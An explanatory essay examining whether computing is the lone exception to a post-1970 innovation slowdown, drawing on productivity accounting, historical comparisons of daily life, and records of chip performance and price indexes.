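# Computing as the exception to an innovation slowdown, and whether it can lift a whole economy

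## The claim about computing and the measures used to test it

The stagnation thesis is the view that technical and economic progress in rich countries slowed markedly from about 1970. Its best-known proponents make an exception for computing. They hold that chips, personal computers, the internet and smartphones kept improving very quickly, while nearly everything else did not. In a 2022 interview quoted on Tanner Greer's blog, The Scholar's Stage, the investor Peter Thiel called computers and the mobile internet "a narrow zone of progress", with little to match them in "the world of atoms". The economist Robert Gordon reaches a similar conclusion from the history of American households. Economists usually group these exceptional technologies as information technology (IT), meaning computer hardware, software and communications equipment, including the chips inside them.

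The claim runs together three statements, any of which could be false while the others hold:

1. Computing improved much faster than other technologies.
2. The other technologies slowed compared with their own past.
3. Gains in computing have not raised living standards broadly, or cannot.

People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of another. A thousandfold fall in the price of a calculation would show that chips improved faster than aircraft engines, but engines might still be improving as fast as they did in 1950. Progress would then be uneven, but there would be little reason to call it stagnation. Or progress might have slowed everywhere outside computing while living standards kept rising, because computing helped other industries enough to make up for the slowdown.

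The last statement also has a weaker version, "have not", and a stronger one, "cannot". The weaker version describes fifty years of records, and a long delay in learning to use computers could make it true for a while. The stronger version is a claim about how economies work, and Greer holds something close to it. He thinks IT only helps people run existing kinds of production better, and that another great boom would need new materials, new means of transport or new sources of energy.

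### Four measures and a workshop

GDP per person is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. GDP per person equals labour productivity multiplied by hours worked per person, so it can rise just because more people take jobs. Capital deepening is an increase in the equipment, software and buildings available per hour of work. *Productivity During and Since the Pandemic* (2024), from the San Francisco Fed, a regional bank of the US Federal Reserve, describes this as more or better "tools". Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined. Its growth is the output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of growth in labour and capital.

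An invented example shows when each measure changes. A village of twenty people has one workshop as its whole economy. Ten of them work there for a total of 400 hours a week and make 400 stools with equipment worth $100,000. A third of the income pays for the equipment and the rest pays wages. First, the owner buys another $12,000 of the same machines. Capital per hour rises by 12%, and because equipment earns a third of the income, output rises by roughly a third of that, or 4%. Next, the workers rearrange the benches so that nobody has to wait for a half-finished stool, and output rises 5% with the same hours and machines. Finally, an eleventh worker joins, with as much equipment as each of the others has.

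| Step | Stools a week | Stools per hour | Change in TFP | Stools per villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 1.00 | – | 20.0 |
| More machines | 416 | 1.04 | none | 20.8 |
| Benches rearranged | 437 | 1.09 | +5% | 21.8 |
| An eleventh worker, equally equipped | 480 | 1.09 | none | 24.0 |

Output per villager rises at every step. Output per hour rises when the machines arrive and again when the benches move, while TFP rises only when the benches move.

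In practice, firms often buy new technology first and reorganise later, sometimes much later. In the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026), the bank's president, Mary Daly, uses electrification as an example. A factory that replaced its steam-powered motor with an electric one but kept the same floor layout made some progress, but the lasting gains came when firms redesigned production around the new power source. Labour productivity can therefore pick up before TFP does. This happened in the 1990s, when output per hour began to pull ahead of TFP in about the middle of 1996, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026).

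The rule behind the stools is an identity that Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, set out for whole economies:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in labour composition) + TFP growth

Labour composition stands for the education and experience of the people at work. The workshop left it unchanged.

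TFP is the term that most resembles technical progress, but it also reflects other things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the official American release, lists technological change, economies of scale, better organisation and the shift of workers and capital from one use to another as factors that can move it. TFP also rises when people work harder for the same recorded hours. Because it is calculated as a remainder and not observed directly, it includes any errors in measuring output or inputs.

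Much capital deepening may be a consequence of TFP growth, because firms buy more equipment when better methods make it more profitable. Fernald and his co-authors point to Robert Solow's standard growth model, in which all long-run growth in output per hour comes from TFP. If TFP grows 1% a year and labour earns two thirds of income, output per hour and capital per hour in that model both eventually grow at 1% divided by two thirds, or 1.5% a year. An economist applying the identity above would then credit half a percentage point of the growth in output per hour to capital deepening, although that deepening would not have happened without the TFP growth.

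The boundary between TFP and capital deepening is even harder to draw for computers, because the technical progress is built into the equipment. When a chip maker learns to put more computing power into the same chip, its own TFP rises. A bank that buys a computer with that chip acquires more capital. The bank's gain counts as capital deepening even though it came from an invention, so looking only at TFP outside the computer industry would miss part of what computers did.

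### The American record to 2019

The table shows average yearly growth in the US business sector, using Federal Reserve figures from 2017 based on a data series by the economist John Fernald. The bottom three rows break down growth in output per hour by source, in percentage points.

| | 1948–73 | 1974–95 | 1996–2003 | 2004–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour (% a year) | 3.21 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 1.30 |
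| TFP | 2.08 | 0.53 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| Capital deepening | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| Labour composition | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

At the first of these rates output per hour doubles in about 22 years. At 1.5% it takes 47.

Later data show much the same slow growth continuing until just before the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's 2024 letter puts growth in output per hour at around 1.5% a year for 2005–19, and Matthes and Seitelman (2020), in *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth*, cite average TFP growth of 0.4% from 2004. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers nonfarm businesses and dates its periods by business cycles, reports annual growth of 1.5% in output per hour and 0.6% in TFP for 2007–19. Its choice of periods also makes growth in the 1990s look slower, at 2.2% a year for output per hour from 1990 to 2000, because that average combines five slow years with five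 fast ones.

Slower TFP growth accounted for almost all of the fall after 1973 (1.55 of the 1.71 points lost). Capital deepening played a larger part in the revival after 1995 (0.50 of the 1.75 points gained), as firms bought large amounts of equipment and software. When growth dropped again, slower capital deepening accounted for a third of the loss.

Economists' estimates of the level of TFP growth vary a good deal, partly because economists differ over how much of the improvement in workers and machines to credit to the inputs. But both of the older estimates collected in a Reed College teaching case, *Information Technology and Productivity*, show the first slowdown, with growth falling by roughly three quarters or more. Edward Denison's estimate falls from 1.66% a year in 1948–73 to 0.08% in 1973–82, and Dale Jorgenson's falls from 0.92% in 1948–73 to 0.25% in 1973–90. The date of the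 slowdown is less certain than its size. Statistical tests put the breaks at 1973, 1995 and 2003, but Matthes and Seitelman, whose model lets TFP growth switch between a fast state of about 2.0% and a slow one of about 0.6%, find that the probability of the slow state rose from the late 1960s and reached 90% only around 1980. The oil embargo came in the middle of that period, so the slowdown has at least one possible cause besides a shortage of inventions.

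A bigger difficulty for the stagnation thesis is the choice of 1948–73 as the standard of comparison. In the Federal Reserve's longer series, output per hour grew 1.73% a year in 1890–1918, 2.73% in 1919–29 and 1.78% in 1930–47. The average weighted by years is about 1.9% for 1890–1947 and about 1.8% for 1974–2016, which includes the good years around 2000. On this measure, the decades since 1973 look much like the decades before 1948, and the postwar quarter-century is the unusual period. The postwar growth rate is also uncertain. An older table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth outside farming at 2.8% a year for 1947–73, which would make the later fall smaller.

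The timing poses problems for both sides. Computers spread through American offices during the first slow period; IBM released its personal computer in 1981 and Apple its Macintosh in 1984. Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth later more than doubled, to near its pre-1973 pace, for about eight years. The San Francisco Fed's *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* attributes the boost to IT and finds that it had since vanished. If that attribution is right, the strong claim that computing cannot lift a whole economy is hard to defend. But smartphones and the mobile internet, which are usually counted among computing's successes, spread entirely within the second slow period.

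Other rich countries had access to the same machines, but their productivity history was partly different. Angus Maddison's estimates, reported in the Reed College case, show TFP growth falling between 1950–73 and 1973–87 from 1.79% to 0.61% a year in France and from 2.14% to 0.50% in Germany, with no change in Britain. Fernald and colleagues find that growth in output per hour rose in the United States and Britain in 1995–2007 but fell in France and Germany, even though TFP growth rose in all four. The later slowdown was general, with growth in output per hour at least halving after 2005 in all five advanced economies compared in a VoxEU column. Fernald and his co-authors give the 2008 financial crisis a secondary role because the American slowdown began several years earlier.

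All these figures average over very different industries, so they cannot show on their own whether technology outside computing slowed. A slow total could come from weak progress everywhere, or from fast progress in a sector too small to raise the total much. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, adds that when one sector's products become cheap, workers and capital often move to less dynamic sectors, which holds the average down. The figures also leave out most schools and many hospitals, because official business-sector data exclude government and non-profit institutions.

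### Why living standards are a wider matter

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025), productivity growth is typically the most important long-run influence on living standards. But a person's standard of living also depends on several things that output per hour does not measure.

Family incomes also depend on who receives the gains from productivity. If the workshop's owner keeps all the income from the extra stools, output per villager rises but the other nineteen villagers are no better off. In the United States, real median family income grew about 3% a year between 1948 and 1973, close to the pace of productivity, and has grown much more slowly since, according to the Atlantic Council. Hourly pay has also diverged from output per hour since 1973. The Council on Competitiveness' *Productivity Gains Alone Do Not Guarantee Broadly Shared Prosperity*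 (2026) reports that divergence alongside a fall in labour's share of GDP, which reached a record low of 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026. A slowdown in family incomes may therefore have causes unrelated to invention.

Prices also matter, and they differ between households. Thiel gives the example of a grandmother who gets a smartphone while the cost of food goes up. Arithmetic partly supports him, since a household that spends 2% of its budget on electronics gains only about 1% in purchasing power when their price halves, and a small rise in rent or food prices will cancel that gain. But this calculation omits any benefits of the phone that she does not pay for, which could be small or large.

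The measures capture health and free time worst. GDP includes spending on medical care, whether or not it helps anyone live longer. The ten workers who rearranged their benches could have kept making 416 stools a week in 381 hours instead of 400, which would have given each of them nearly two more free hours a week. Output per hour would have risen by the same 5%, but GDP per person would not have changed.

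Several kinds of evidence bear on the three statements. Comparisons of daily life before and after 1970, along with productivity accounts for separate industries, can show whether the rest of technology slowed. Engineering and price records can show how much faster computing advanced, and why. Growth accounting estimates how much chips and computers added to the whole economy, and growth theory describes when fast progress in one sector lifts the total. Statistical studies of the firms and industries that use computers test whether the gains reached them. Consumer evidence covers free services, unmeasured quality and household incomes. The investment booms of the late 1990s and the AI years can be used to compare spending on computing with the growth that followed.

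## Historical comparison: how widely daily life changed before and after 1970

Much of the evidence that technology outside computing slowed is historical. Writers on both sides compare how much daily life changed in the century before 1970 with how much it has changed since, and they disagree mostly about which changes to count.

Thiel made his case for a slowdown in *The End of the Future* (2011), a National Review essay, and has often summed it up since as fast progress in "bits" (computers, software and the internet) and slow progress in "atoms" (nearly everything else, including energy, transport, medicine and farming). His plainest example is travel speed, which rose over four centuries with faster ships, then railways, cars and aeroplanes, and fell when airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), he adds that "technology"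 in 1967 would have meant rockets, new medicines and high-yield crops as well as computers, but now usually means computers alone. In a New York Times interview excerpted in the blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), he describes a loss of velocity rather than a complete stop.

### Speed, fuel, medicine and crops

Thiel is right about speed. Jet airliners flew at about 600 miles an hour in 1970 and fly slightly slower today. But Concorde only ever carried a wealthy few, while passenger miles flown in the United States rose about eighteenfold between 1960 and the early 2010s. A family that took the bus across the country in 1965 and flies now travels roughly ten times as fast. The stagnation writers cannot easily dismiss this as the spread of an old invention, because much of the improvement in American life in the 1950s also came from the spread of old inventions,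 such as refrigerators, cars and indoor plumbing.

Thiel's argument about energy has held up poorly. In a 2011 essay excerpted in Dan Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, he noted that real oil prices had risen above their 1979–80 peak, and that Richard Nixon's goal of full energy independence had shrunk to Barack Obama's goal of one-third oil independence by 2020. Drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2020 the United States exported more petroleum than it imported. Nuclear power supports his argument better. Engineers knew how to build reactors, but American utilities stopped ordering them in the late 1970s. Thiel blames a fear of spreading nuclear weapons after India tested a bomb in 1974. If he is right, nuclear power stalled because it lacked permission, and the engineering could have kept improving.

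For medicine, Thiel cites the life expectancy of American men, which was 67.1 years in 1970, 71.8 in 1990 and 75.6 in 2010. He calls the drop in the gain, from 4.7 years to 3.8, deceleration. But official statistics put the 1950 figure at 65.6, so men gained only 1.5 years in the two decades before 1970, and by this measure health improved faster after the supposed break. The largest gains came in the first half of the twentieth century, when clean water and better hygiene cut deaths from infectious disease. Thiel has also said that Alzheimer's research made "zero progress" in 40 to 50 years, a claim that Engadget's *Peter Thiel is utterly wrong about Alzheimer's* disputes. There has been some progress, though a patient hoping for a cure could fairly call it slow: the drug lecanemab, which American regulators approved in 2023, slowed patients' decline by about a quarter in an eighteen-month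 trial.

How much progress in farming has slowed depends on the measure. By Thiel's figures, grain yields rose 126% between 1950 and 1980 but only 47% over the next three decades, so yearly growth fell from about 2.8% to 1.3%. But a field that yielded 100 sacks in 1950 would have yielded 226 in 1980 and 332 three decades later, so the gain fell by about a sixth, from 126 sacks to 106. The hours an American farmer needed to grow 100 bushels of wheat fell by about 2.3% a year between 1890 and 1930, 3.5% a year between 1930 and 1965, and 2.3% a year between 1965 and 1987, with slower progress since. Until the late 1980s, wheat farming followed much the same course as output per hour in the whole economy, with unusually fast growth in the middle period.

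In his broadest comparison, Thiel says that average American incomes rose 350% after inflation between 1932 and 1972, and 22% between 1972 and 2012. These dates exaggerate the slowdown, because 1932 was near the bottom of the Great Depression and part of the earlier rise was recovery. GDP per person roughly doubled between 1972 and 2012, so the 22% must describe a narrower measure of income, probably one closer to typical pay.

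### Whether computing hid the slowdown

Thiel and the chess champion Garry Kasparov wrote in the Financial Times in 2012 that genuine progress in IT from the 1970s to the 2000s had masked relative stagnation in energy, transport, space, materials, agriculture and medicine. This would explain why few people noticed such a large slowdown outside computing.

The claim that computing masked stagnation could mean that people who saw their computers improve every year assumed everything else was improving too. It could also mean that gains from computing raised the national averages, hiding worse performance in the rest of the economy. This second reading can be tested against accounts for separate industries. In an essay the year before, Thiel wrote that progress in computers and failure in energy had roughly cancelled out, leaving incomes flat since 1973. The second reading fits poorly with that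 account, because flat incomes would have exposed the stagnation.

The psychological version is harder to test, and Thiel has since given other reasons why people were slow to notice. In The Spectator's *I've been allergic to AI for a long time* (2025), he says that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher's tax cuts and deregulation lifted growth and hid the problem, and that globalisation gave growth another lift in the 1990s. In the New York Times interview, he guesses that the internet added perhaps one percentage point a year to GDP growth for 10 or 15 years, which would make an economy 10 to 16% larger. His complaint there is mainly that progress is too narrow, and he would also like trips to Mars and cures for dementia.

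### Inventions that could happen only once

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argues that many of the great improvements of 1870–1970 could happen only once, which would explain the slowdown without a cultural failure. He has cited a calculation that a North Carolina housewife in the 1880s walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water. A tap ended that work, a gain that could not be repeated. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet. Central heating and air conditioning made houses comfortable all year. These inventions changed food, clothing, housing, transport, health and work, whereas IT after 1970 mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information.

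Gordon supports this history with growth figures, which Jason Crawford quotes in his 2021 Roots of Progress essay *Technological stagnation*. Output per hour grew 2.82% a year in 1920–70 and 1.62% in 1970–2014. TFP grew 1.89% a year in the earlier period and less than 1% a year in every decade since 1970, although decade averages hide the burst that began in the mid-1990s. The starting year matters a good deal, because output per hour grew more slowly in the decades just before 1920, when electric light, telephones and cars were new. These inventions apparently took decades to raise output, so slow growth now is weak evidence that people are inventing little.

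Crawford also quotes Gordon's figures, used by the economists Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood, which show American economic growth falling from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–16. The drop is large, but it came a generation too late to support a break in 1970, and the later decade includes a financial crisis.

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil puts the decisive period even earlier than Gordon does. Greer's essay *Has Technological Progress Stalled* summarises two of Smil's books, which trace modern life to inventions of 1867–1914 such as the steam turbine, the internal combustion engine, the electric motor, reinforced concrete and synthetic ammonia. Of later inventions, Smil thinks only nuclear fission, rocketry and solid-state electronics matter as much. He imagines that the electric grid of 1900 would have baffled the best engineer of 1800, but that Thomas Edison would have recognised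 most of the grid of 2000. This test works well for new kinds of machine but largely misses improvements to existing ones, such as a modern car that uses half the fuel of an old one and protects its driver in a crash.

If Smil has the dates right, Americans around 1970 were finishing the installation of technologies that inventors had worked out before the First World War. That would make it hard to blame the slowdown on the culture of the 1960s, as Thiel partly does.

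Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) extends the idea of one-time gains beyond inventions. He argues that Americans grew rich by picking "low-hanging fruit", meaning free land, the major technologies of the industrial age and the many bright children with little schooling. Sending a clever farm child to high school brings a large gain, as piping water into a house does, but a country can do it only once for each child. Cowen also doubted that the internet had produced much revenue or many jobs. He expected the stagnation to end when science produced new low-hanging fruit.

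### Taking out the leading sector

Crawford at first rejected the whole argument. The mathematician Eric Weinstein had suggested mentally removing the screens from a room and asking how we would know, apart from matters of design, that it isn't 1973. Crawford thought this was a trick, because each technology tends to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, expanding rapidly and then levelling off. Electric power grew slowly once everybody had it, while inventors and investors moved on to something else. So at any date the newest field will be growing fast and the mature ones slowly, and anybody who leaves out the newest will find stagnation in the rest.

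Suppose an economy has five equally important technologies, and in every generation a different one improves by 5% a year while the other four improve by 1%. Average progress is always 1.8%, but without the leading technology, it is always 1%. Every generation therefore looks stagnant "except for" its leading technology, even though progress has not slowed.

Now suppose that in an earlier generation four of the five improved by 5% and the fifth by 1%. The average was 4.2%, and without one of the leaders it was still 4%. Progress outside the leading technology has since fallen from 4% to 1%, which is a real decline. A fair test of the thesis must therefore remove a leading technology from both periods.

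Crawford changed his mind when he drew up a timeline of inventions and found that the past looked like the economy with several leaders. He divides technology into manufacturing, agriculture, energy, transport, medicine and information. Between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, five revolutions transformed all six areas: industrial chemistry, oil and the combustion engine, electric power, electronic communication, and the germ theory of disease. Since about 1970 he counts only one, digital computing. The closest other candidates are container shipping and genetic engineering. Computers have helped farmers and factory managers, but Crawford points out that earlier technologies had such side effects too, in addition to the direct breakthroughs in each area.

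The score of five to one is rough. Crawford counts electric power and electronic communication separately but groups computers, the internet and mobile phones together. His earlier period also lasted about a century, while the later one had lasted only fifty years when he wrote. Splitting digital technology in two and adjusting for the difference in length would give a ratio of about five to four. That would still favour the earlier period, but by too little to support a strong conclusion.

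Electricity was the leading technology of the 1920s, when the share of American homes that had it rose from about one third to two thirds. Even without electricity and radio, most families would have been living differently by the end of the decade. The number of cars rose from 8 million to 23 million, in a country of about 30 million households, and doctors began treating diabetes with insulin.

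In the 2010s, smartphone ownership rose from a minority of American adults to about four in five. Outside computing, the decade brought the shale boom, cheap LED bulbs and pills that cured most cases of hepatitis C in about three months. Solar panels came to supply 2 to 3% of American electricity, and electric cars reached about 2% of new car sales. These were real advances, especially the hepatitis drugs, but few of them changed daily life for an ordinary household. Crawford's later view holds up for these two decades.

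The case for a slowdown is weaker if recent decades are compared with the 1890s instead of the 1920s. Americans owned about 8,000 cars in 1900, and fewer than one home in ten had electricity in 1907. Cars and electric light were then at roughly the same stage as electric cars and solar power in the 2010s: they worked and were improving, but were still rare. A sceptic in 1900 could have set aside the railways and the telegraph and concluded that little else was happening.

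Writers making these comparisons can choose which decades and examples to use. Crawford's list of technologies that never arrived includes supersonic travel for everyone, nuclear-powered homes and cures for cancer and heart disease. The list partly reflects the pace of progress and partly how rash the forecasts of the 1950s were. The American death rate from heart disease, adjusted for age, has fallen by about two thirds since 1970. Crawford's observation that heart disease and cancer are still the leading causes of death doesn't show this decline, because it only ranks the causes.

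There are also no agreed weights for adding up the examples. Weighting by household spending would make computing count for little, because people spend far more on housing, transport and food, while weighting by hours spent looking at screens would make it count for a great deal. Virginia Postrel, in *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future*, objects to ranking great physical works above the new things that computers let people want and do. Thiel himself raised this difficulty in 2011, when he asked who could compare progress in nanotechnology, cryptography and hundreds of other specialised fields. Historical comparison can show that change after 1970 reached fewer parts of the home, but without agreed weights it cannot measure the rate of progress.

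### Recent exceptions in the physical world

Several physical technologies have improved very quickly since 1970, some of them mainly after Thiel published his essay, and their connection with computing varies. After inflation, solar modules cost more than a hundred times as much per watt in the mid-1970s as they do now. Their makers used silicon and borrowed knowledge and materials from the chip industry, but they could not copy its main method, shrinking the parts, because a panel needs area to catch sunlight. Most of the fall in price came from larger factories, thinner wafers and more efficient cells. Lithium-ion batteries benefited from early demand for electronics. Their price has fallen by about 97% since Sony began selling them in 1991, and for the first two decades the buyers were largely makers of camcorders, laptops and phones, who would pay a high price for a light battery. Car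 makers started buying them after the electronics industry had paid for much of the learning that made them cheaper.

Shale drillers used computers more directly, to turn echoes from underground rock into maps and to steer the drill sideways through a thin layer. But oil companies had been fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid since the late 1940s, so the boom combined digital tools with an old technique.

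Reusable rockets also combine older technology with computing. SpaceX first landed the booster of an orbital Falcon 9 rocket in December 2015. The engines burn kerosene, as the first stage of the Saturn V moon rocket did, but the booster could not land without fast onboard computers. By common estimates, a Falcon 9 carries a kilogram to low orbit for about a twentieth of the Space Shuttle's cost. The shuttle was unusually expensive, though, and compared with the Saturn V the saving is closer to half.

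Scientists could start work on the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 from a genetic sequence that Chinese researchers posted online in January 2020, without waiting for a sample of the virus. Regulators authorised the first of the vaccines that December. Cheap gene sequencing, which depends heavily on computing, made the quick start possible. The vaccines also needed decades of laboratory chemistry to stop the body from destroying the mRNA and to carry it into cells. Trials and manufacturing took up most of 2020.

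These cases weaken the claim that nothing outside computing improved much. Those in which computers helped also weaken the claim that computing's benefits were confined to a few areas. By the end of 2020 Cowen was suggesting that the great stagnation might be ending, citing mRNA vaccines and SpaceX among his reasons. Thiel has changed his view less, and for different reasons. In an interview with the publisher Mathias Döpfner, published as *Peter Thiel: The AI Crisis, Europe’s Decline & the Battle for America* (2026), he said he had changed his mind "to some extent". He still thought that progress in the physical world had slowed since the 1970s, but said people were now debating whether AI was advancing too quickly. A year earlier he had compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s and doubted that it would be enough to end the stagnation.

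## Engineering and price records: how fast chips improved and why

The claim that computing improved much faster than other technologies is the easiest part of the stagnation thesis to check, because progress in chips, unlike progress in daily life, has several agreed measures. Engineers can count the transistors on a chip and time how long it takes to run a standard program, and economists can compare both results with the maker's list prices.

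A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a leading chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, which people now call Moore's law. The number on Intel's microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, doubled at close to that rate for decades. Kortum and Pillai, in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, a 2014 discussion of a paper by John Fernald, put the doubling time at 2.08 years. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling every 2.08 years from then gives nearly 4 billion by 2014.

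### What a smaller transistor could do

Chip makers use light to print circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. When they make the lines 30% narrower, each transistor needs 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its old area, so about twice as many fit. A finished wafer usually costs more with each generation, but for decades it cost far less than twice as much, so each transistor became cheaper. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), Byrne, Oliner and Sichel report that the smallest features shrank from 10,000 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide in 1969 to 22 in 2012.

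A smaller transistor also switches faster, because less electric charge has to move to turn it on. Faster switching normally produces more heat, and so does packing in more switches. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how to avoid both problems. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

where capacitance is the charge it stores per volt. A 30% shrink cuts capacitance to 0.7 of its old value. If designers cut the voltage to 0.7 as well, they can raise the frequency by about 43%, and the transistor uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49, of its old power. Its power and its area both fall by half. The same piece of silicon then holds twice as many transistors, runs 43% faster and gives off no more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

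It broke down in the mid-2000s because designers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that works at a lower voltage must also turn on at a lower voltage, and then it does not turn off completely. The current that leaks through it rises roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt cut from the turn-on voltage. By the time chips ran at about one volt, leakage used a large share of their power. The table shows what one more 30% shrink does with and without a voltage cut.

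| Ratio to the previous generation | Voltage cut to 0.7, faster clock | Voltage unchanged, faster clock | Voltage unchanged, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

If heat had kept doubling with every generation, it would soon have destroyed the chips, so designers mostly stopped trying to raise clock speeds. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004, more than a hundred times the rate of the company's 1990 chips. Two decades later, Intel's fastest desktop processors reached about 6 billion, and only in short bursts.

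Intel used the extra transistors to put several cores, each a complete processor, on one chip. Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work among them. If a program can divide 80% of its work but must do the rest in order, four cores make it 2.5 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than five times as fast. Programmers also had to rewrite their software to get even that speedup, whereas a faster clock had sped up old programs without any changes.

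### Three periods of progress

Kortum and Pillai's series for Intel show the break clearly. The bottom row of this table combines their figures for performance and line width.

| | 1974–92 | 1993–2003 | 2004–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in performance (% a year) | 28 | 55 | 25 |
| Years to make lines 30% narrower | 3.43 | 1.89 | 2.06 |
| Performance gain from each such step | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |

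At these rates, performance rose about 80-fold in the ten years to 2003 and about sevenfold in the nine years after 2004. Progress sped up in the 1990s because shrinks came almost twice as often, with each bringing the same gain as before. It slowed after 2004 because each shrink brought a much smaller gain, although shrinks still came about every two years.

A separate record for desktop chips agrees fairly well. It uses scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body that sets benchmark tests. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports growth of 60% a year in 1990–2000, 41% in 2000–04 and 29% in 2004–13. The last figure comes from a test that runs several tasks at once, so extra cores raise the score.

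Even the slowest of these rates doubles performance in about three years. Jet airliners got no faster over the same half-century, and labour savings in wheat farming averaged 3.5% a year at their best. Computing improved much faster than most other things, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on the boom years of the 1990s.

### How to price a better chip

Buyers care about price as well as performance. To compare the prices of products that keep changing, statisticians use quality-adjusted price indexes, which record a price fall when a product improves but sells for the same price.

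*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of two Intel desktop processors. Intel introduced the i5-6400 in 2015 at $182 and its replacement, the i5-7400, in early 2017 at the same price. Both had four cores, the same amount of fast on-chip memory and the same power rating, but the normal clock speed rose from 2.7 to 3.0 billion cycles a second. Measured per billion cycles a second, the price fell by 10%, from $67 to $61.

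The traditional official method, a matched-model index, tracks each product's price for as long as it is on sale and averages the changes. Each of these chips cost $182 throughout its life, so the index would show no change. If Intel had cut the old chip to $164 when the new one arrived, the index would have shown the 10% fall. The method works only if sellers cut the prices of old products when better ones come out.

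The size of the price drop also depends on the measure of quality. Both chips can briefly run faster when only part of the chip is busy, and that top speed rose from 3.3 to 3.5 billion cycles per second. Adjusted for top speed, the price fell by less than 6%.

Economists use hedonic indexes to try to separate price changes from changes in chip quality. They fit an equation to the prices of many chips to estimate how much more buyers pay for extra performance or other features. They count any price change that differences in those features don't explain as a true price change.

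### The dispute over the official index

Intel used to cut the price of older chips routinely. Byrne and his co-authors found that every desktop chip Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had its list price cut within a year. The share dropped to about 60% for the chips of 2004–09 and about 20% for those of 2010–12. Intel may have changed its pricing, or it may have started giving large customers discounts that don't appear in its list prices. Outsiders can't tell which, but a matched-model index is inaccurate in both cases.

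Researchers built hedonic indexes that use SPEC scores to measure quality, and compared them with the official producer price index and with hedonic indexes based on technical features such as clock speed and core count.

| Average price fall (% a year) | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48 | 26 | 6 |
| Hedonic index, SPEC performance | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| Hedonic index, technical features | 41 | 18 | 14 |

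Before 2004, the official index fell slightly faster than the others, so it missed none of the decline. A very large gap opened later. A chip that cost $100 in 2009 would have cost $78 four years later at the official rate and $11 at the rate Byrne and colleagues prefer. Average list prices of new chips fell 11% a year over 2000–13, even without adjusting for quality, which makes the official figure of 6% hard to believe.

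But the 42% is hard to believe too. When economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official index, repeated the calculation with similar data, they got a fall of 45% a year for 2009–13. The estimated fall shrank to 30% when they used the SPEC test that gives full credit for extra cores, although Byrne and his co-authors report that the choice of test made little difference in their data. It shrank to 9% when the Bureau's economists used nine measures of quality. The test behind the 45% estimate leaves out much of what buyers pay for. Three Intel chips with almost identical scores on it cost $117, $339 and $999, largely because they had two, four and eight cores.

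Adding more measures does not always improve an index. Clock speed had stopped rising because of heat, so an equation that relies on it can miss real gains from better design. Byrne and his co-authors raise this objection to the index based on technical features, which implies that chips hardly improved after 2004.

The equation itself is another reason the fall is so large. In the regressions for 2009–13, a chip with 1% more performance sold for about 2.6% to 2.9% more, so a 10% improvement at an unchanged price counts as a price fall of more than 20%. This is reasonable for a buyer who must have the fastest single machine, but it exaggerates the gain for one who could do the same work on two cheaper machines.

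A simpler check uses Adams and Sawyer's figures for Intel desktop chips that cost between $200 and $299. The chips' average score on PassMark, a performance test, rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 at the end of 2019. That is about 11.5% a year, so the price of a unit of performance fell by roughly 10% a year. Taken together, the evidence suggests that this price still fell very fast after 2009, by somewhere between 10% and 30% a year.

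The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its method in 2018, partly in response to this criticism, according to Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*. It began with desktop processors, using an equation that it planned to re-estimate every quarter, and added server processors with the July figures. Applied to desktop chips from January 2009 to March 2015, the new method would have made a modest difference, with the official microprocessor index falling by 39% in total instead of 31%. The bureau had accepted that its old method was flawed, but not that prices were falling by 42% a year.

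Chip prices also reflect profit margins. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* raises the possibility that some of the rapid fall in prices during the 1990s came from Intel earning less on each chip, which would make technical progress look faster than it was. A rise in margins has the opposite effect.

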